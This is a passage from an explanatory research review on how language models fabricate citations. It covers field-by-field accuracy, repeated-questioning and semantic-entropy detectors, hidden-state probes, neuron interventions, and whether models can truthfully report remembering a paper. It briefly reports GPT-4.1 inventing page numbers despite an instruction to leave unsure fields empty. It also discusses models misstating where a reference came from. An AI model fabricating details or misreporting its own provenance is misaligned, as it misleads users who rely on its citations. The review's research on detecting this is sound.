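Niimi also calculated how strongly each field's correctness correlated with the logarithm of the citation count, but only for the 68 partly wrong references.

| Field | Correct at 15 references per prompt, lowest to highest model (Chen and colleagues) | Correlation with log citations (Niimi) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 10.9–40.2% | 0.60 |
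| First author | Not scored separately | 0.50 |
| Co-authors | Not scored separately | 0.57 |
| Whole author list | 3.4–13.3% | Not scored |
| Journal or venue | 12.5–38.6% | 0.37 |
| Year | 21.5–40.6% | 0.04 |
| Volume | Not scored | 0.25 |
| Pages | Not scored | 0.31 |
| DOI | 6.4–53.5% | Not scored |

These results seem to conflict. Niimi concludes that models learn titles and first authors early and hardly learn years. In Chen and colleagues' study, models do worst on authors and about as well on years as on titles.

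For authors, the difference in scoring explains most of the conflict. Chen and colleagues scored the author list as a whole, so one wrong name could make the entire list count as wrong. If a model got each name right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a five-name list right only 17% of the time. Niimi scored the first author separately and found that co-authors were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Zhong and colleagues also found that later authors were missed more often. Among GPT-4o's answers with at least one correct name, the model missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. A model can therefore get first authors right fairly often and still get nearly every full list wrong.

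Part of the answer for publication years is that accuracy and correlation measure different things. If a model gave the right year for 35% of obscure papers and 35% of famous ones, its accuracy would match Chen and colleagues' figures, but the correlation between accuracy and citations would be zero. Guessing could produce this pattern, because a topic's well-known papers often fall within a few years of each other. Niimi similarly suggests that the model picks a plausible year for the topic.

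Both studies also have flaws that widen the gap between their results for publication year. Niimi's prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four printed errors give the year as 2023, though the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022, so GPT-4.1 may have copied the sample. Niimi also left the 15 fully correct references out of the field analysis. A famous paper therefore stayed in only if the model got something wrong, which would weaken the correlation most for whichever field tends to go wrong last.

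Chen and colleagues' method may overstate how often models get years right. When a reference had no DOI, their software chose the best match from ten candidates, partly by how close the years were, and then checked the reference's year against that match. For a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, 21.5% of years were scored as correct but only 10.9% of titles. At least 10.6% of its references therefore had a year scored as correct alongside a wrong title, which is weak evidence that the model remembered a publication date.

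The measures thus explain almost all of the conflict over authors and could explain the conflict over years. But the models also differ, and GPT-4.1 may store years differently from smaller open models. To find out, researchers would have to score first authors and years on the same references and compare the years with what a model could guess from the topic alone.

### Labelling one reference field by field

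One error that Niimi reports shows how much we can infer from these clues. GPT-4.1 gave the title "Switch Transformers: Scaling to Trillion Parameter Models with Simple and Efficient Sparsity", which belongs to a real paper with 3,143 citations, but it got most of the other details wrong.

| Field | GPT-4.1's version | Real record | Likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | As above | The same | Recalled | High |
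| Shazeer | First author | Third author | Recalled or inferred | Low |
| Other authors | He, Strope, Roy, Wu | Fedus, Zoph | Inferred or invented | Low |
| Year | 2023 | 2022 | Inferred from the topic or copied from the prompt | Moderate |
| Venue | NeurIPS | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | Inferred | Moderate |
| Volume | 36 | 23 | Inferred from the venue and year | Fairly high |
| Pages | 8580–8594 | 1–39 | Invented | Moderate |

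The title is the clearest case of recall. It has twelve words, several of them unusual, and the model is very unlikely to have guessed them all in the right order without remembering the paper. The citation count also suggests that the model saw many references to the paper in training. Shazeer's name is harder to judge. The model may have remembered that Shazeer co-wrote this paper, or it may have guessed a prominent author on the subject, since Shazeer also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. If the other four names were those of frequent collaborators of Shazeer's, that would suggest inference.

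NeurIPS publishes many papers on this subject, so it is a natural guess. Its 2020 proceedings are volume 33, which makes volume 36 the one for 2023, and the model seems to have chosen the volume to match its incorrect year. The page numbers look invented, although they could belong to another paper in the same proceedings. GPT-4.1 supplied them despite an instruction to leave a field empty if it was unsure.

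Because the title identifies the work, the whole reference counts as a recalled citation with errors. An honest provenance statement would be "I remember a paper with this title, I think Shazeer was one of its authors, and I filled in the rest." Developers could reasonably use the title as a training example of recall. They should leave out the authors' names or label them "uncertain", because confidently labeling them as either recalled or reconstructed could teach the model to misreport how it produced them.

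## Testing a citation by questioning the model again

A single reference offers only a few clues about whether the model remembered it, but we can ask the model more questions. If GPT-4.1 remembers who wrote the Switch Transformers paper, it should name the same people each time someone asks, whereas made-up names should vary.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built a detector on this idea, which they borrowed from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw rather than confirm it. The paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2024. The models they tested are now obsolete, so their figures are mainly of historical interest, but newer studies still use parts of the method.

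### Direct and indirect queries

A direct query is a question to the model about whether a reference exists. Agrawal and colleagues wrote three versions. The first contains only the question, the second adds that a language model produced the reference, and the third also includes other references for comparison. They asked each version ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

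For an indirect query, Agrawal and colleagues gave the model only the title and asked who wrote the work. They did this three times, in separate conversations. The same model then compared each pair of answers and estimated how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The score was the average of the three estimates.

The number of names two lists share, divided by the number of distinct names across both, can replace the model's estimate of their overlap. If the three answers are {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C}, the first two lists share two of four names, so their overlap is 0.5. The second and third also have an overlap of 0.5, and the first and third are identical, so their overlap is 1. The mean is 0.67. If the answers were {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} and {G, H, I}, no two lists would share a name and the mean would be 0.

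The test needs some randomness in the answers. At a temperature setting of 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, so it would give much the same list every time, even for a paper that doesn't exist. Agrawal and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which the model picks tokens according to its own probabilities.

### What the 2023 experiment found

Agrawal and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4) and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They asked each model to list five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's judgments matched the Bing results for at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the highest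 rate, at 76.7%.

For GPT-4, the indirect query separated real from fabricated titles with an AUROC of 0.878, and the simplest direct query reached 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the indirect query beat all three direct ones. Neither kind of query worked well on the two smaller Llama models.

Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best AUROC for every model, probably because the two kinds of query fail on different titles. A model tends to answer "yes" to a title that merely sounds plausible, such as "A survey on X", but it may give different authors each time it is asked. It may also recognise a real title but be unable to name the authors.

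Agrawal and colleagues printed the indirect scores for 60 of GPT-4's titles. Of the 30 fabricated titles, 26 scored 0. Of the 30 real ones, 19 scored 1, and the other 11 ranged from 0 to 0.78. A cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected nine real titles and accepted three fabricated ones. High agreement was therefore good evidence that a work existed, but low agreement was weaker evidence that it didn't.

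Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model can in a sense "know" when it is fabricating, and that better methods of generating text might reduce fabrication without changes to training. Their results support this much better for GPT-4 than for the small models. But they couldn't see the training data and labelled titles by web search, so an AUROC of 0.878 doesn't show how well agreement between answers identifies titles the model recalled.

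### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full author-agreement test on models from 2025 or 2026, but several studies have repeated parts of it. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) showed complete references to twelve models without search tools and asked them directly whether each reference was valid and how confident they were. Most of the faulty references were real ones that the researchers had altered, for instance by swapping the authors or changing the venue.

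The table shows results for six of the models on the main set of 1,119 references. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, so lower is better.

| Model | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.05 |
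| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.32 |

Most models did worst on swapped authors and on titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Those errors are hard to spot without an exact memory of the reference. The false-alarm rates are unstable. In a smaller test, rewording the question shifted a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September with the same prompt and references, presumably because the system behind the model's name had changed.

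In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna about references from published papers, again without search. It caught only 120 of 467 faulty references but wrongly flagged just 54 of 2,889 valid ones. On the same references, GPT-5.2 had earlier caught 366 and wrongly flagged 1,379. The newer model may have learned more, but its threshold for calling a reference fake is also much higher. Many of the fakes were also hard to catch by recognising the title, since 185 of the 423 that Tong and colleagues examined were real works with only the authors wrong.

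These two studies test what models know about references from elsewhere, while Naser tested ten models on references they produced themselves, sending each request three times. References that appeared in at least two of a model's three answers were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared in only one. This is the best evidence that repetition still helps identify real references with newer models, although most of the models in the study were small. Fame may explain some of the difference, since models tend to repeat well-known papers, which are real. Discarding every reference that appeared only once would also discard some real works.

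### Confidence, probability of truth and semantic entropy

The easiest check is to ask the model how sure it is. The table shows that some models state their confidence quite accurately and others don't. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged the fewest real references of the twelve models, yet it was among the worst calibrated. Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately.

A related measure is called P(True). The model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True". Many commercial systems don't reveal these probabilities, but asking a yes-or-no question many times gives an estimate, as when the direct query is asked ten times.

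Semantic entropy, which *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) traces to a 2024 paper by Farquhar and others, measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. A program samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, two answers belong together if each implies the other. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, the semantic entropy is

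H = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when all three answers fall in one group and about 1.10 when each falls in its own group. "Shazeer, Fedus and Zoph" and "Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer" would count as the same answer, although the names are in a different order.

Strict grouping ignores partial overlap between author lists. In the earlier example, {A, B, C} appears twice and {A, B, D} once, which gives an entropy of about 0.64. Replacing {A, B, D} with {D, E, F} doesn't change the entropy, because the group sizes are still two and one, but the mean overlap falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Overlap therefore seems the better measure when answers can be partly right.

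### The cost of asking again

For each title, Agrawal and colleagues used three author questions, three comparisons and thirty direct questions, or 36 queries in all. With GPT-4, these queries used about 2,160 tokens per title, roughly a hundred times as many as generating the title. The indirect part alone used about 580. At May 2023 prices, all the GPT-4 queries for 1,000 titles cost about $74. The researchers called their methods "impractically expensive". Naser's repetition test costs less because it only triples the number of requests.

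*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method for estimating semantic entropy from fewer samples, which outperformed earlier estimators in several settings. Some detectors need no further queries. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors and whether it contains "et al." On models left out of its training, it averaged an AUROC of 0.834. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.878 for GPT-4 because the references and models differ, but the result suggests that future tests of repeated questioning should include a text-only classifier as a baseline.

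Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that searching a publication index would detect fabricated references more accurately than questioning the model again. The extra queries are easier to justify when they reveal something about the model's memory that an index can't.

### When agreement misleads

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4 made up the book title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three conversations. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the made-up title "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", GPT-4 named John Tukey in two of three conversations, because he wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

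Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors in answers to general-knowledge and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's first, wrong answer. Across four open models, semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. Selecting errors this way almost guarantees the drop, because answers that all mean the same thing have the lowest possible entropy. P(True) doesn't depend on repeated answers in this way, but its AUROC also fell, from a range of 0.67 to 0.85 to a range of 0.53 to 0.75.

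Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If citations follow the same pattern, repeated questioning will miss a growing share of the remaining fabrications as models improve.

Asking a second model can help. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Naser found that 87.4% of titles given by two models were real, compared with 16.5% of titles given by only one. A second model's agreement is evidence that the work exists, but it doesn't show whether the first model remembered it.

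Real works can also fail the test. Two of the 30 real GPT-4 titles scored 0, including "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing". A model may get only the first author right, as in many of the references that Topaz and colleagues collected. Its three answers might then be {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {A, F, G}, which have a mean overlap of 0.2. Scoring the first author separately would catch some of these cases.

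The size of this problem depends on the model. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses). But Opus gave correct authors for 78.7% of these papers, and Sonnet for only 28.7%. A cutoff chosen for Opus would probably reject many real papers that Sonnet identified correctly.

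Agreement also means little if all the questions are asked in one conversation. After naming Hillier and Lieberman once, a model can copy the names from its context window, and the overlap will be 1 whatever its weights contain. Each question should therefore be asked in a new conversation that includes the title but not the authors' names.

### Recall or a stable guess

Even without copying, a model may answer consistently because it stored the author list, or because the title suggests particular authors so strongly that it guesses them every time. The operations research book doesn't exist, so GPT-4 can't have recalled the author list from a record of it. It probably inferred the names from the similar title it did know. Agreement between answers can separate references with a strong basis in memory from those with a weak one, but it can't distinguish recall from confident inference.

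Recognising a reference as real isn't proof of recall either. Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors. They counted a paper as recalled if the overlap between the model's answer and the true author list was at least 0.5. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers, Sonnet 4.6 recalled 10% and Opus 4.7 recalled 29%. When given the full references, Opus accepted as real 84% of the papers it had failed to recall.

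Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that Opus is well calibrated and doesn't flag a paper just because it is unfamiliar. But Opus may have recognised some papers without being able to name their authors, much as GPT-4o could pick out author lists that it couldn't produce. It may also have accepted references because they looked plausible. Every paper in this test was real, so a model that always said "valid" would have scored perfectly. Opus caught most faulty references in the main test, which counts against it always saying "valid", but that test mostly covered older papers.

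Two controls would help separate recall from stable guesses. Researchers could run the author-agreement test on papers too new for the model to have seen, to see how often guessing alone produces high agreement. They could also vary the title. If GPT-4 names Hillier and Lieberman for almost any title containing "operations research", the names come from the topic.

Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran these controls on author agreement. Without them, consistent answers can justify the statement "I have a strong association between this title and these authors", but not "I remember this paper". Even the weaker statement relies on an outside program to compare the answers, so this consistency doesn't show whether the model itself can introspect on where a reference came from.

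## Reading fabrication from a model's internal activity

Repeated questioning uses only a model's answers, but anyone with the model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while writing a reference. If these numbers differ between real and fabricated references, a simple program might detect a fabrication without questioning the model.

### How to build a probe for citations

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. This list has 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts some property, such as whether a reference is fabricated.

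To build a probe for citations, researchers first record the hidden states for each reference's tokens at a chosen layer. They usually average these states, so that each reference has a single list of numbers, **h**. They then check whether each reference exists and label it real or fabricated. Finally, they divide the references into training and test sets that share no questions or topics. Otherwise the probe could learn that the model often fabricates references on maritime law, for example, and score well without detecting anything about individual references.

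Training then finds a list of weights **w** and a number *b* for the formula

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the reference is fabricated. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced the weights (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0. The sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.62. The last step is to calculate the AUROC on the test set.

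Researchers keep the classifier simple because, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains, a linear probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode in linear form, whereas a more complex classifier might compute the answer itself. This restriction seems to have little effect on performance. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear and more flexible probes differed by at most 0.01 in AUROC across 12 comparisons.

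Probes are also fast, taking less than a millisecond once the hidden states are available. But for a commercial model, normally only the developer can use one.

### A citation probe on an 8B model

Naboulsi tested probes on Tülu 3 8B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. The model had answered 900 questions on law, medicine and science. The software could locate 2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real citations in its answers.

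The first probe was trained to detect truthfulness in general, using 4,026 true and false statements unrelated to citations. It separated new true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.947, but scored only 0.434 on citations. Twenty probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so 0.434 is no different from guessing. No layer scored above 0.528, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. Naboulsi reads this as a failure to transfer to citations, which leaves open whether the hidden states contain some other sign of fabrication.

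They do seem to. A probe trained on half the citations and tested on the other half, from different questions, scored 0.886.

The citation probe might only have learned to recognise hard questions. To check, Naboulsi measured how often the base model gave any citation for each question, and trained a second model, the difficulty baseline, to predict this from the same hidden states. The baseline scored 0.522 when used to detect fabrication. On questions about obscure or non-existent works, the citation probe scored 0.895 and the baseline 0.530.

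The difficulty measure is crude, however. It uses four answers per question, and the base model cited something in only about a fifth of its answers. Whether a base model cites anything is also a poor guide to how hard a particular work is to remember. The result rules out one simple version of the difficulty explanation, but a better test would use the work's citation count.

A bigger gap in the experiment is the lack of a baseline that uses only the citation's text. Naser's text-only classifier scored 0.876 on new citations from models included in its training data. It could use clues such as "et al.", which appeared in 22% of the real citations and 5% of the fabricated ones. A citation's hidden states also carry information about its wording, so the probe may have relied on similar clues. The probe's and classifier's scores come from different models and labels, and a linear version of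 the classifier reached only 0.726, so the probe may well have detected something beyond these clues. Without a text-only score on the same citations, we can't tell how much.

The experiment also used a compressed copy of the model, with each weight stored in four bits, because Naboulsi had no budget left and a graphics card with only 12 gigabytes of memory. The full-precision model had written the answers. Compression probably doesn't destroy the signal, since *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports successful probes on compressed models, but its best scores come from easy pairs, such as Paris and Berlin as answers for the capital of France. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, which the study plan named as the main model, remains untested.

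Some evidence from another model of that size suggests that probes also work on larger models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes probes that flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the model's layers raised the probe's score to 0.90. These figures cover all kinds of entities, not just citations, and the labels are noisy. Claude 4 Sonnet assigned them using web search, and in a test on passages with planted errors, it caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

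### Separate probes for titles, authors and dates

A reference can have the right title and the wrong authors, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each field. They used references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of their nine models. They tagged each field, ran the references back through the model, and treated every token's hidden state as a training example. They trained on 80% of the topics and tested on the rest.

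Each probe scored between 0.812 and 0.922 on its own field, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other fields, which is close to guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately. This would fit the Switch Transformers reference, where GPT-4.1 apparently remembered the title and filled in most of the rest. If their conclusion holds generally, there may be no single internal signal that a model remembers a work.

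Another possible explanation is that titles consist of words and years of digits, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other because the clues look different. The separation also varies between models, and the probes transferred between fields noticeably better when the researchers repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B.

The year probe was probably reading the year itself, because it scored best (0.830) at layer 2 of 64, when the model had done little processing. It could score well that way if, for example, the model was right more often when it wrote 2017 than when it wrote 2023. The author probe peaked at 0.935 in layer 46 but scored at least 0.892 at every layer, so most of its success may also come from the names alone. Some topics also overlap, including two on self-supervised learning, so the same famous paper could appear in both the training and the test set.

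The two studies also recorded slightly different things. Naboulsi recorded hidden states with the original question still in the context window, so these states closely approximate the model's activity as it wrote. Chen and colleagues recorded the model's activity as it processed a finished reference, which is closer to a test of recognition.

### Amplifying and suppressing neurons

A probe shows that hidden states correlate with errors, but not that they cause them. To look for causes, Chen and colleagues searched for individual neurons linked to errors in each field. In Qwen2.5-32B, each layer has 27,648 of these units, which makes about 1.77 million in total. They measured each neuron's contribution to its layer as

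|*a*| × ‖**v**‖ / ‖**y**‖

where *a* is the neuron's activation, **v** is the list of weights that carries it into the layer's output, **y** is the whole output, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector.

They then trained a classifier on these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that met two criteria: the classifier selected them in more than 60% of the runs, and their higher activity went with more errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met both criteria.

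Finally, they had the model write new references while they multiplied the activations of one field's neurons by a fixed number. The table shows how often that field was correct.

| Field | Unchanged model | Its neurons amplified fourfold | Its neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
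| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

For every field, amplifying the neurons chosen for it lowered the model's accuracy on that field. Some of the drop may come from disturbing any neurons at all, since there was no test of amplifying random ones, and switching off random neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points. Amplifying one field's neurons also changed accuracy on other fields. With the title neurons amplified, the model got no author lists right, while amplifying the DOI neurons raised accuracy for years from 48.5% to 57.7%.

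Switching the neurons off helped noticeably only for titles and authors, by about six points each. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain is roughly six references and could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues mainly compare the method with switching off random neurons, which makes the method look better, but a user would care how it compares with the unchanged model.

Switching off neurons can't add a memory that the weights lack. If the improvement is real, it might come from the model choosing papers it remembers better, since the prompt specified only a topic. The experiment shows that these neurons influence accuracy, but not that they represent fabrication.

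### Whether a name is familiar

Other research looks for signals that arise before the model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied whether models represent how familiar a person or thing is. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **c**

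Each **d** is a fixed direction, called a feature, and **c** is a constant. Most of the activations *a* are zero for any token, and the features with nonzero activations often respond to something a person can recognise.

The researchers asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they looked for features that were active only on known entities or only on unknown ones. One feature responded to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine".

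These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states, the smaller Gemma model declined almost every question about unknown entities and even one about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

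The features that the researchers found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have reused a distinction the model had already learned. This is encouraging for training models to make honest provenance statements, because the training might not have to create the underlying signal.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have a similar mechanism, in which declining is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and "known answer" features, which respond to familiar entities, suppress that group. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

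The same mechanism can produce a wrong citation. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku responds that it can't confidently name one. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. Features for familiar entities are weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough makes the model decline to answer. It seems that the familiar name triggered an answer and the model then produced a well-known paper from the right field.

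This is an inferred citation, and a familiarity detector would have missed it because Karpathy's name can be familiar to a model that hasn't memorized any of his papers. But the evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so this mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

### Recall of knowledge and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such cases reflect a general limit. In their view, a model's internal states mainly show whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, and they reveal errors only when the errors come from a lack of knowledge. Their example is a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. This association gives the right answer when the model is asked where he studied and the wrong answer when it is asked where he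 was born, but the internal process may look much the same in both cases.

To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the person's name. For each question, they blocked the model's attention to the name and compared the probabilities of the next token before and after, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

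JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

This value is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. A wrong answer was classed as an associated hallucination if its value was higher than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

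Probes on Llama separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but for associated hallucinations the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69. Repeated questioning had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. This resembles what Tan and colleagues found for errors that a model repeats every time.

The same difficulty appeared in training. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new ones, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to decline questions that had led to associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% of new ones.

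One objection is that the sorting partly determines the result. Cheang and colleagues classed hallucinations as associated if they depended on the name about as much as correct answers do, so some internal similarity was inevitable. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but reply that corrupting other parts of the computation, which played no role in the sorting, also affected both groups in similar ways. This weakens the objection, but those parts aren't fully independent of the sorting, because information from the name has to pass through them.

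It's also unclear whether the probes detect recall of a fact or just a familiar name. A person's Wikipedia page views alone separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The best probe reached 0.93, so most of its success could come from recognising famous people. The study covers only short facts about people, in two fairly small models.

### Whether this limit helps with provenance

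If internal states track recall better than truth, that is bad for detecting errors but could be good for telling whether a source was remembered or reconstructed. A recall detector would correctly label a fake reference learned from published papers as remembered and a lucky guess as reconstructed, while a perfect truth detector would get both wrong.

The categories correspond only partly, however. An unassociated hallucination resembles an invented citation, since the model has little relevant knowledge to draw on. An associated hallucination resembles an inferred citation. The model associates Obama with Chicago much as it associates Karpathy with deep learning, and in each case it turns a real association into a false claim. But correct answers include both recalled facts and successful guesses.

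On this reading, the results suggest that a probe could separate invented citations from the rest but would struggle to separate inferred citations from recalled ones. Such a probe would still be useful for some purposes, such as letting a model warn that it has almost no basis for a reference. But it might well have classed the RFM reference in Niimi's study as remembered, because that reference drew on real authors and a real journal.

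The high scores of citation probes seem to conflict with the claim that probes can't detect errors based on real associations. Fabricated citations often resemble real ones. Only 6% of the citations that Naser classed as fabricated bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work, so models probably inferred many of them. If the claim were true, Naboulsi's probe should have scored much lower than 0.886.

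Timing may be part of the explanation. Cheang and colleagues mostly read hidden states from the question, before the model had given its answer. Naboulsi and Chen and colleagues read them over the tokens of the citation itself. By then the model has processed the combination of title and names, and its hidden states may reflect a mismatch between them. The wording of the citation may also indicate that it is fabricated. A long reference may also require so many details that even an inferred one contains parts the model knows little about.

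Researchers could narrow this down by scoring a citation probe separately on fabrications that closely resemble real works and on those that don't. Cheang and colleagues recommend the same kind of split for hallucination detectors in general. A direct test would need different labels, because all the citation probes here were trained on whether a reference, or a field of one, was correct. To detect recall, a probe should be trained on references for which researchers controlled the model's exposure during its training. The test set should include real papers that were not in the model's training data but that it could guess.

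### What a successful probe shows

A score of 0.886 means a classifier outside the model can usually rank a fabricated citation above a real one. Naboulsi's study plan, written before the experiment, explicitly ruled out the further claim that the model knows a citation is fake. The classifier may rely on information in the hidden states that the model never uses.

The signal may not concern the memory of the model that wrote the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports that a probe trained on one model can detect fabrications in text from other models. *Grounding Probes* uses the hidden states of a separate model that only reads the finished answer. These results don't rule out a memory signal, because models trained on similar text will remember many of the same papers. But a successful probe may instead be detecting that a reference is implausible,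 which any well-read observer could also notice.

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Changing the known-entity features affects whether the model refuses to answer, but has a weaker effect on what it says about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given film, player, song or city, and told it to answer yes or no. Gemma tended to answer "yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the familiarity features shifted its answers only slightly, although the same kind of intervention could make it refuse almost every question.

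A developer could still use a probe without solving this problem, by having software read the hidden states and attach a warning that a reference resembles others that turned out not to exist. The warning would come from the software, and it would concern the reference's accuracy rather than its origin. The model itself can honestly state where a reference came from only if the information about recall influences what it says about that origin.

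## Whether models can report where a citation came from

When a user asks a chatbot "Do you actually remember this paper?", the model produces its answer the same way it produced the reference, by predicting text. The answer "Yes, I remember it" may reflect a stored record of the paper or only the way assistants tend to answer such questions.

### A test for "I remember this paper"

A model's report about itself counts as introspection here if it depends on the model's internal state and is more accurate than the guess of an outside observer who sees the same text. The statement "I remember this paper" must meet both conditions to count as introspection.

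The report has to depend on the internal state because a model can describe itself correctly without consulting that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. The comparison with an observer is needed because everything a model writes depends on its hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model also uses hidden states to judge the sentiment of a text, but nobody counts that as introspection, since another reader could reach the same verdict.

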